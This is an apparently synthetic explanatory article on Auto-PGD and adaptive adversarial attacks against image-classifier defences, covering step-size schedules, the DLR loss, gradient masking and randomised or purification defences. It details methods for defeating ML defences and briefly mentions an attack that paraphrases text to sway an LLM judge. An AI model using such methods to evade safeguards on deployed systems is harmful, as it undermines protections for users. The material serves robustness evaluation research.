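# Can one attack test every defence? Auto-PGD and the need to adapt attacks to each defence

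## What does it mean to adapt an attack to a defence?

Auto-PGD is an algorithm for testing image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". It searches for adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020).

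Researchers run such attacks to find out whether a defence works. A defence may be a special way of training the classifier, a filter that cleans the picture first, or a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. There are many defences, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) puts the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3,000 papers. Most defences have fared badly when people other than their creators attacked them. Auto-PGD is attractive because anyone can run it on a new model without tuning it. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough or whether each defence needs an attack built against it, and the two sides use the word "adaptive" to mean different things.

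### Adversarial examples and threat models

Let $x$ be a picture that the classifier correctly assigns to class $y$. An adversarial example is a picture $x'$ that is close to $x$ but that the classifier assigns to a different class. The threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, may do and may know, sets how close $x'$ must be. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count the threat model as part of the defence, because without one, either no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works or any experiment could.

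The standard example uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has three values (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The usual threat model lets the attacker change each number by at most 8. Because programs often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, researchers often write this limit as 8/255, or about 0.031. The limit is small enough that a frog still looks like a frog. Real attackers don't have to obey such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues call threat models of this type highly limited. They still defend them because the rules are exact and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

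In a white-box attack, such as Auto-PGD, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and everything one can compute from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who receive the model's scores from those who receive only its final answer. Evaluators of defences usually grant white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

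### Projected gradient descent

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. The formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities. For example, logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "ship" give "cat" a probability of about 0.88.

An attack also needs a loss, a single number that grows as the classifier does worse on the picture. The most common choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. For the cat above, the loss is 0.13. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase it. The attack can work out how to change the picture from the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

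Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the plainest way to use this information. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attack starts at a random point in the allowed region around $x$ and then repeats one update:

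$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_x L$ its gradient. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel value should go up or down, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_S$ then moves any value that has left the allowed region $S$ to the nearest value inside it. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8, Mądry and colleagues used a step size of 2.

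A picture with two pixel values is enough to follow the procedure by hand. Suppose the original is (100, 50), so the first value may range from 92 to 108 and the second from 42 to 58. Suppose also that the loss keeps growing as the first value grows, but peaks when the second value is 45. With a step size of 3, and starting for simplicity at the original, the attack moves to (103, 47) and then to (106, 44). The second value has passed the peak, so its gradient changes sign. The next step leads to (109, 47), and the projection pulls 109 back to 108. One more step gives (108, 44). If the classifier errs only where the first value exceeds 107 and the second lies from 44 to 46, the attack succeeds after four steps.

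With a step size of 8, the attack never succeeds. It alternates between (108, 42) and (108, 50) for as long as it runs. An evaluator who happened to choose 8 would record the classifier as robust on this picture.

### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can check every change, because a single CIFAR-10 picture, with 17 possible settings for each of its 3,072 values, has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for very small networks.

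Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the pictures the classifier still labels correctly. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the classifier certainly fails on that picture. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have missed one, as the attack with a step size of 8 did above. The count is thus an upper limit on the number of pictures that have no adversarial example. Certified methods prove a lower limit, though according to Croce and colleagues it is often far below the true number.

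Mądry and colleagues' own results give an idea of the size of the error. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network in several ways:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One large step along the sign of the gradient | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Stopping at the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points. High accuracy under attack can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which.

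A defence can also beat a particular attack without making the model any safer. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The known attack shifts the letters back by 13. Changing the cipher's shift to 14 defeats this attack, but the new cipher is as weak as the old one.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

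Every run of PGD adapts in a modest way, since it computes a new gradient for each picture at each step and so changes each picture differently. Some authors call an attack adaptive because it does this kind of search. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses the name Adaptive Search-Based Attack for an evolutionary algorithm that mutates and paraphrases text to sway a language model acting as a judge.

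Auto-PGD adds self-tuning, halving its step size during the run when progress on the loss stalls. In the two-pixel case, a cut from 8 to 4 would move the attack from (108, 42) to (108, 46), where it succeeds. Croce and Hein use "adaptive behaviour" to describe how the algorithm, given more iterations, explores for longer and ends at a higher loss. The self-tuning does not change the loss function, the way the gradient is computed or the choice of model to attack, and these can matter more than the step size. One CIFAR-10 defence in their tests had an accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with a different loss, although both runs used the same step-size rule.

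The dispute is about the work a person does before the run, which is to study the defence, work out why existing attacks might fail on it, and redesign the attack accordingly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) supplied the definition that the field still uses. It defines an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then change their defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the evaluator has to start again from the new version.

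*ATAC* (2025) gives an example of such a redesign. It presents a defence for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The defence makes altered copies of an incoming picture and corrects the picture when a measure computed from those copies passes a threshold. The paper also presents an attack that pushes the measure over the threshold to trigger the correction, while raising the loss of the whole system, including the correction. A general-purpose attack could hardly include this step, because the threshold is specific to this defence.

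### Static attackers and Auto-PGD

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defines a static adversary, the opposite of an adaptive one, as an attacker who does not know that any defence is in place and generates adversarial examples with existing methods. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) had already compared attackers with perfect and with limited knowledge of a classifier. Both kinds of attacker had to stay within a maximum distance of the original sample.

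Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. One of the ten detectors they examined was a classifier of handwritten digits, retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. They first attacked the original, unprotected network and passed the results to the protected one, which flagged 98.5% of them. Then they aimed the same attack algorithm directly at the protected network. It succeeded every time, and the average change to the picture grew by only about 10%. For a similar detector that ran as a separate network, they also had to write a new function that combined the classifier's and detector's scores, and with it they again reached 100%.

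Auto-PGD fits neither definition well. A static attacker does not know about the defence, but someone who runs Auto-PGD normally does, and gives the algorithm the complete defended model with its gradients, as Carlini and Wagner did with the retrained classifier. However, the procedure, which Croce and Hein fixed in 2020, stays the same whatever the defence contains. Auto-PGD is therefore an unadapted attack with full access. This makes it a much more serious test than the static attacks of 2017, so their failures do not by themselves count against it.

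An attack designed for a specific defence can still be weak. Thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, blocks ordinary gradient steps (a form of gradient masking). Its developers designed an attack to get round this and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues built a stronger attack that reduced accuracy to 0% under the same perturbation limit.

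The distinction is also used outside image research. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether certain data was used to train a model. Against one defence, a naive attacker scored 0.548 (0.5 is chance), while an attacker who knew the defence and changed the attack's statistic scored 0.694.

### The question in precise form

The hope that one attack could test every model dates back to when PGD became the standard test. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse errors than PGD does, and described PGD as a "universal" adversary of that type. Croce and Hein also wanted a protocol that works without fresh tuning for every new defence, but they offered theirs, AutoAttack, only as a minimal test and not as the ultimate one. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, including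 two forms of Auto-PGD.

On the other side, Carlini and colleagues argue that no attack is universally strongest, because each rests on assumptions about the model, and that the settings of existing attacks suit the defences they were developed on. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, go further and argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated (2020).

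Both positions make a prediction about the same quantity. Write $R_a(D)$ for the accuracy that a defence $D$ keeps under an attack $a$, and let $a$ be a procedure that its designers fixed before they knew $D$. The quantity is the gap

$$R_a(D) - \min_b R_b(D),$$

where $b$ ranges over all attacks within the same threat model, including any that an expert might build for $D$ alone. The gap is never negative. Can a procedure fixed in advance keep it small on defences it has not met? Since nobody can compute the minimum, evaluators have to put the best attack that anyone has found so far in its place, and the gap they measure may itself be too small.

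## What does Auto-PGD adjust by itself, and what does it leave fixed?

PGD needs a step size, and no single value suits every classifier. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which studies classifiers for cybersecurity data, traces an odd result in an earlier paper by the same team to this choice. The earlier paper had found PGD weaker than an attack that takes a single large step, even though PGD is meant to be a refinement of that attack. It had used a conventional step size of 0.01, which was the weakest of all the values the team later tried. PGD grew stronger as the step size increased, and from 0.05 upwards it was stronger than the one-step attack.

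Croce and Hein find three faults in ordinary PGD: its step size never changes, it ignores how many iterations are left, and it does not adjust when the loss stops rising. Auto-PGD starts with very large steps and checks at set points in the run whether to halve them.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Let $\epsilon$ be the largest change that the threat model allows for each pixel value, and $\alpha_t$ the step size at iteration $t$. Auto-PGD moves in two stages:

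$$u^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^t + \alpha_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right)$$

The first line is the ordinary PGD step. The second adds momentum by moving three quarters of the way to $u^{t+1}$ and adding a quarter of the previous move. Croce and Hein included this term to keep some of the previous direction, because the early steps are so large.

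The first step size is $2\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8$, that is 16, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Large steps let the attack search the whole region, and small steps let it improve on the best point it has found.

The step size can change only at checkpoints. The first interval takes up 22% of the run, and each later one is three percentage points shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 6%. If $d_j$ is the length of interval $j$ as a share of the run, then $d_1 = 0.22$ and

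$$d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\ 0.06).$$

In a run of $N$ iterations, checkpoint $j$ comes at iteration $(d_1 + \dots + d_j)N$, rounded up. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halved its step at all eight, the step would fall from 16 to 0.0625.

At a checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

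1. The loss has risen on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After a halving, the attack also goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

In the two-pixel example used earlier, the original is (100, 50), each value may change by up to 8, and the classifier errs only where the first value exceeds 107 and the second lies from 44 to 46. The loss grows with the first value and peaks when the second is 45. Suppose the loss falls off equally on both sides of that peak and the attack starts at the original. The first step, of size 16, leads to (108, 42). After that, the first value stays at 108 while the second moves through 52, 47, 42, 52.75, 47.4, 42 and so on, never landing between 44 and 46.

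By the first checkpoint, the loss has risen on 8 of 22 steps. This is below the threshold of 0.75 × 22 = 16.5, so Auto-PGD cuts the step size to 8 and returns to its best point, (108, 47). An ordinary step from there would lower the second value to 42, the edge of the region. Auto-PGD takes three quarters of that step, to 43.25, then adds a quarter of the jump back from 42 to 47, which is 1.25. This brings the value to 44.5, where the attack succeeds, while plain PGD with the same step size never found the gap.

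The second condition catches a case that the first misses. An attack can loop, with the loss rising for four steps and then falling back to where it started. The loss then rises on 80% of the steps, which is enough to avoid a halving under the first condition, although the attack is making no progress. The second condition triggers the halving because the highest loss found so far has not changed. The exemption after a recent halving gives a new step size at least one interval to produce a higher loss.

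Because the checkpoints are set as fractions of the run, a run of 1,000 iterations keeps its first step size for 220 iterations. Its first 100 iterations therefore differ from a complete run of 100, and usually reach a lower loss. Very short runs leave little room for this schedule. Torchattacks, a software library with its own version of Auto-PGD, runs ten iterations by default. With that setting, it checks progress after the second step and then after every step.

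Although Auto-PGD adjusts itself automatically, an implementation of it can still fail. *AttackBench* (2024) compared many implementations of the same attacks. On one model, Croce and Hein's original code succeeded on every input, while the Torchattacks version succeeded on 5.2%. The benchmark recorded one forward pass and no gradient computation for the Torchattacks version, so it had apparently stopped before its first step. An evaluator who saw only the resulting accuracy might have concluded that the model was very robust.

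### Why cross-entropy fails when logits are large

Choosing the step size well is no help if the gradient is zero. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

The weight on each logit's gradient depends on the probabilities. For example, a three-class classifier might output logits of 10, 8 and 3, where the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.880, 0.119 and 0.001, so the weights are −0.120, 0.119 and 0.001. These weights give the attack a usable direction, which lowers the first logit and raises the second.

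Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which class the classifier picks for any picture, so it has the same adversarial examples. But the logits are now 1000, 800 and 300, and the second class has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which rounds a number that small to zero. The correct class then gets a probability of exactly 1, and all three weights become 0, so the gradient is zero too. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would still work, but a gradient of zero leaves the picture where it is, whatever the step size.

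Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 model that classifies 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%. Ordinary PGD became far more effective when they first divided the logits by a constant, although the division changes none of the classifier's decisions.

Cross-entropy has another weakness, even when the gradient is sound. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the classifier errs when another class has a higher probability. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one picture. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and its closest rival 20.24%, so the classifier is still right, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% and the rival 57.45%, so the classifier is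 wrong, yet the loss is lower, at 1.057. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose the first version. Liu and colleagues estimate that such cases make up 1.5% to 3% of the inputs in their tests.

### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. The numerator is the difference between the logits of the strongest wrong class and the correct class. Dividing it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits removes the effect of scale.

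For the logits 10, 8 and 3, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 3) = −2/7, or about −0.29. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/700, which is the same number, and adding 50 to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 as long as the classifier is right, and becomes positive only when another class has the highest logit. In Liu and colleagues' example, the loss is about −0.36 for the picture from the failed attack and 0.13 for the one from the successful attack, so it ranks them correctly.

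Carlini and Wagner's older loss uses only the numerator. It avoids the second weakness of cross-entropy, but it still depends on scale, giving −2 and −200 for the same two sets of logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, the two losses did about equally well on most models. When they differed, Carlini and Wagner's was up to 21 percentage points worse and never more than 5 points better.

There is also a targeted form, which pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

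$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because the old one can make the loss constant, which gives it a zero gradient. Suppose the logits are 10, 8, 3 and 1 and the target is the third class. With the old denominator, the loss would be (3 − 10)/(10 − 3) = −1, and it would stay at −1 however the logits moved, as long as their order remained the same. With the new denominator, the loss is −7/8 and can change. An attack with this loss runs once for each target. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture.

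The extra runs often make the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs), the targeted form gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 percentage points. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the untargeted form usually did better.

The untargeted form of the loss needs at least three classes, because it uses the third-highest logit, and the targeted form needs at least four. Neither is defined for a two-class classifier such as a spam filter, so its evaluator has to use cross-entropy or write another loss.

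DLR is not always the better choice, even where it is defined. Some defences make random choices while they classify, so the same picture may get different answers. Cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR against every defence of this kind that Croce and Hein tested. On one of them, it left an accuracy of 7.19%, compared with 12.63% for DLR. They explain that cross-entropy keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class, which helps when an adversarial example has to fool the classifier repeatedly.

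### How much better than PGD is it?

To separate the effect of the step size from that of the loss, Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD on 43 models. The six versions were PGD with and without momentum, each with step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They repeated the comparison for three losses. The column for fixed-step PGD gives the version that did best most often, which had momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$:

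| Loss | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six | Average accuracy, fixed-step PGD | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The first column is a demanding test because Auto-PGD had to beat whichever of the six was best on each model, and an evaluator would not know in advance which one that was. Automatic step sizes lowered the average accuracy by only one or two points, while changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR, with Auto-PGD in both cases, lowered it by more than five.

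Averages hide what a bad step size can do on a particular model. These are results for four of the CIFAR-10 defences, all with cross-entropy and, for PGD, without momentum:

| Defence | PGD, $\epsilon/10$ | PGD, $\epsilon/4$ | PGD, $2\epsilon$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
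| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

The second and third defences need opposite settings. Tuning PGD on one and reusing the setting on the other would have overstated the other's robustness by 8 to 13 points. Auto-PGD, which was built to avoid this problem, comes within about a tenth of a point of the best result on both without any tuning.

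In the last row, however, the largest step works best by far, and Auto-PGD does worse because it shrinks its steps when the loss doesn't rise steadily. Croce and Hein observe that Auto-PGD loses to PGD mainly on models of this type, and they attribute this to gradient masking. When the gradient is unreliable, PGD with a huge step amounts to a partly informed random search, which can work better than following the gradient carefully. Even the 62.52% greatly overstates the model's robustness, since Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered its accuracy to 37.54%.

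### What stays fixed

The user chooses the loss before the run, and Auto-PGD doesn't check during the run whether another would work better. Liu and colleagues' results suggest how much may depend on the loss. Their attack, SDM, has a fixed step size but changes its loss in stages. It first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers those of the second, third and further classes in turn so that the probability of the strongest wrong class rises. On three image collections and two network types, its average success rate was 3.9 to 4.6 percentage points higher than Auto-PGD's.

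The comparison isn't quite even. Auto-PGD had ten runs of 50 iterations, while SDM could use 500 in a single run. Auto-PGD also probably used the cross-entropy loss, judging by how close its results are to those of ordinary PGD. On one defended network, PGD succeeded on 48.47% of inputs, Auto-PGD on 49.37%, an attack by Carlini and Wagner on 53.70% and SDM on 54.43%, so most of the difference seems to come from the loss. SDM also brings back some of the tuning that Auto-PGD removed, because the user must divide the iterations into cycles, stages and steps, and Liu and colleagues warn that new models may need new settings.

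Auto-PGD also uses the gradient exactly as the software computes it. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An expert might replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients, a technique called BPDA, but Auto-PGD has no rule for detecting the problem or making the substitution. It also attacks only the model the evaluator gives it, even when it would be easier to find adversarial examples on a related model and try them on the complete defence.

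In its standard form, Auto-PGD computes the loss and its gradient once per iteration, assuming that a second computation would give the same result. If a defence adds random noise, both vary between computations, so the halving rule may count lucky draws as progress. For such defences, Croce and Hein manually changed the attack to average 20 gradient computations at each step (a use of EOT) and to use the untargeted losses. Torchattacks offers the averaging as an option, but by default it computes the gradient only once per step.

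Auto-PGD's goal is also fixed, which is to find a picture that the classifier gets wrong. If the defence includes a detector, an attacker also needs the detector to accept the picture, but neither the cross-entropy loss nor the DLR loss has a term for the detector. The attack may therefore move towards pictures that fool the classifier but that the detector rejects.

Finally, Auto-PGD leaves the shape and size of the region $S$ fixed. The 2020 version covers two shapes, and other shapes required a new design. One of the two limits the change to each pixel value separately, as in the examples so far (the $L_\infty$ norm). The other limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the $L_2$ norm).

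### Redesigns for other kinds of change

The $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a common limit on this total is 12. An attacker may concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over thousands. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that earlier versions of PGD for this norm mishandled the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

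Suppose again that a picture has two values, originally (0.9, 0.5), that the total allowed change is 0.5, and that a gradient step leads to (1.6, 0.9). The earlier attacks first found the nearest point within the total limit, which is (1.3, 0.6), and then cut 1.3 down to 1. The result, (1, 0.6), uses only 0.2 of the allowed 0.5, because the other 0.3 had gone to raising the first value above 1, the highest value a picture can contain. The nearest point that respects both limits is (1, 0.9), which uses the full 0.5. Croce and Hein proved that one can compute this exact projection about as quickly as the old one.

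The step itself had to change too. If only the total counted, the fastest way to raise the loss would be to spend everything on the one value with the largest gradient. Since that value soon reaches 0 or 1, the best step in fact involves more values, and how many depends on the picture and the gradient. An earlier attack, SLIDE, always changed the same share of values, and the best share turned out to differ between classifiers. The new version sets this number during the run, along with the step size:

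| | Auto-PGD (2020) | Version for $L_1$ (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| First step size | $2\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| Reduction | Divide by 2 | Divide by 1.5, but never below $\epsilon/10$ |
| Checks | At shrinking intervals, from 22% to 6% of the run | After every 4% of the run |
| Reason to reduce the step | The loss rises too rarely, or the best loss has stopped improving | The number of values to change has fallen by no more than 5% since the last check |
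| Values changed in each step | All | A fifth at first, later two thirds of the number changed in the best picture so far |
| Momentum | Yes | No |
| Limit during the run | $\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$, then $2\epsilon$, then $\epsilon$ |

The step size can also return to its initial value, which never happens in the 2020 version. The shrinking limit in the last row gives the attack a better starting point. The attack spends the first 60% of its iterations in regions larger than the threat model allows, then moves to the nearest permitted image.

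With 100 iterations and cross-entropy, the new attack found more adversarial examples than any competing attack on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models. On one of them it left an accuracy of 13.1%, compared with 18.4% for the next best attack. The twelfth model is known for masking its gradients, and the new projection and step rule can't do much about a misleading gradient. On that model, the new attack left an accuracy of 41.4%, compared with 33.3% for SLIDE and 20.2% for a black-box attack that uses no gradients.

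Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call Auto-PGD one of the best attacks for the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms, but it only tests whether an adversarial example exists within a given limit. They adapted it to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. Their version shrinks the limit after each success and widens it after each failure, separately for each picture, and adjusts the step size in proportion. When a selection procedure chose the most useful mixture of attacks for each of the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms, it kept the new version with both losses every time, so neither loss made the other redundant.

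### A hybrid of the two losses

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) tests using both losses in a single run. In its simplest variant, the gradient that Auto-PGD computes at its starting point, before the main loop, comes from cross-entropy, and all later gradients come from the untargeted DLR loss. Only one gradient changes, but the first step has size $2\epsilon$, so under the $L_\infty$ norm it moves nearly every pixel value to one end of its range. The cross-entropy gradient therefore determines the corner of the region from which the DLR steps begin.

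They tested the idea on networks trained to be robust. These are the accuracies and running times for one network on CIFAR-10 and one on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | Time | Tiny ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 272 s | 37.43% | 648 s |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 276 s | 32.52% | 647 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s | 31.44% | 648 s |
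| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s | 36.45% | 648 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 31.28% | 3,294 s |

The hybrid performs nearly as well as the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on Tiny ImageNet. Reversing the order is worse than using DLR alone. Another variant spends its first few steps pushing the picture away from the tenth most likely class. It reached 67.44% and 31.40%, but in this form it needs a classifier with at least ten classes.

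All these gains are small because cross-entropy already worked fairly well on these networks. In the cross-entropy results that Al-Najjar and Jelasity report, it was at most about six points behind the targeted attack, whereas on the model with vanishing gradients it was 38 points behind. On such a model, the hybrid's first gradient would be close to zero, and the run would amount to ordinary Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The hybrid uses the losses in the same order and switches between them at the same point for every defence.

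## Why does an attack that breaks one defence fail against another?

An evaluator can reuse an attack against a second defence in two ways. They can test the second defence on the adversarial images generated against the first, or they can rerun the attack so that it computes new gradients on the second defence and produces new images.

Reusing pictures made to fool one network is a weak test of another unless the two are nearly identical. Even networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations if they started training from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues note that fooling a second network often takes a considerably larger change than fooling the one under direct attack. Even the best attacks of this type typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim that a defence keeps 40% accuracy.

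Rerunning Auto-PGD on the new defence avoids this problem, but the attack can still fail. Every form of PGD depends on conditions that hold for ordinary networks but not for all defences. The gradient at one picture must indicate how the loss changes over a whole step. The defence must respond to the same picture in the same way each time, and the software must compute gradients accurately through everything the defence does. Finally, a higher loss must mean that the attack is closer to an adversarial example.

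### Steps without a usable gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a defence gives attackers no useful gradients even though adversarial examples still exist. Training can cause it by producing a network whose gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues call it obfuscated gradients when the defence's design makes masking unavoidable. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They distinguish three types: shattered, stochastic, and exploding or vanishing gradients.

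Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a non-differentiable step. Rounding is the simplest example. A subtler one is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that was designed to invalidate the gradient. In each layer of the network, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, the values 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50 become 0.90, 0.51 and 0. If a small change to the picture raises the third value to 0.52, the result is 0.90, 0 and 0.52, and the next layer receives a very different input.

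This network has a gradient that is correct at the point where the attack computes it, but only holds until the next switch between winners. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss jumped to a new level after changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range. A typical PGD step of 2/255 is about 0.8% of the range, so it can move the image past several jumps that the gradient doesn't reflect. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

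Numerical errors can also shatter gradients, as when very large logits make a model's gradients zero. Tramèr and colleagues studied another defence, which applied $\log(\exp(y))$ to its outputs. In theory this returns $y$ unchanged, but $\exp(100)$ is already too large for single precision. The extra step made the gradients unstable, and removing it was enough to break the defence.

### Randomness

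When a defence makes random choices, a gradient computed from one run reflects only the choices made in that run, but the attacker needs an image that the defence misclassifies on most runs.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 1, but individual computations of it vary with a standard deviation of 4. If this variation follows a normal distribution, a single computation gives the right sign only about 60% of the time. PGD uses only the sign, so 100 steps move the value about as far as 20 correct steps would. If the attack averages 20 computations before each step, the sign is right about 87% of the time.

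Restarting the attack is a poor substitute for averaging over many random draws, because each step still relies on a single draw. ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the picture, was originally tested with several restarts, which Tramèr and colleagues consider typically insufficient. Attacks that use no gradients also do badly against random defences, because they compare the outputs for two slightly different pictures and the noise can reverse the comparison.

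Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. One random defence in the same study misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, someone who submits the same unaltered picture twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one error. If an evaluator counts a single error as a success, the measured success rate will mostly reflect the number of attempts.

### Purification and other loops

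A purification defence runs an optimisation before it classifies a picture, adjusting the picture many times to make it more like those in its training data. The attack has to work back through every adjustment to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues compare this to differentiating an extremely deep neural network.

The chain rule multiplies the gradient by another factor for each repetition. If each of 200 repetitions halves the gradient, the result is about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, and if each doubles it, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Single precision covers only about $10^{-45}$ to $10^{38}$, so the computer stores zero in the first case and infinity in the second. Less extreme factors need not stop PGD, since the sign of a tiny gradient is as useful as that of a large one, but rounding errors accumulate over the repetitions and can make the sign wrong.

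One defence runs its own gradient attack on every incoming picture, counts the steps until the classification changes, and rejects the picture if the count is too high. Because the count is a whole number, it stays the same under most small changes to the picture, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Detectors

Auto-PGD's losses have no term for a detector, and raising them can even make a picture easier to detect.

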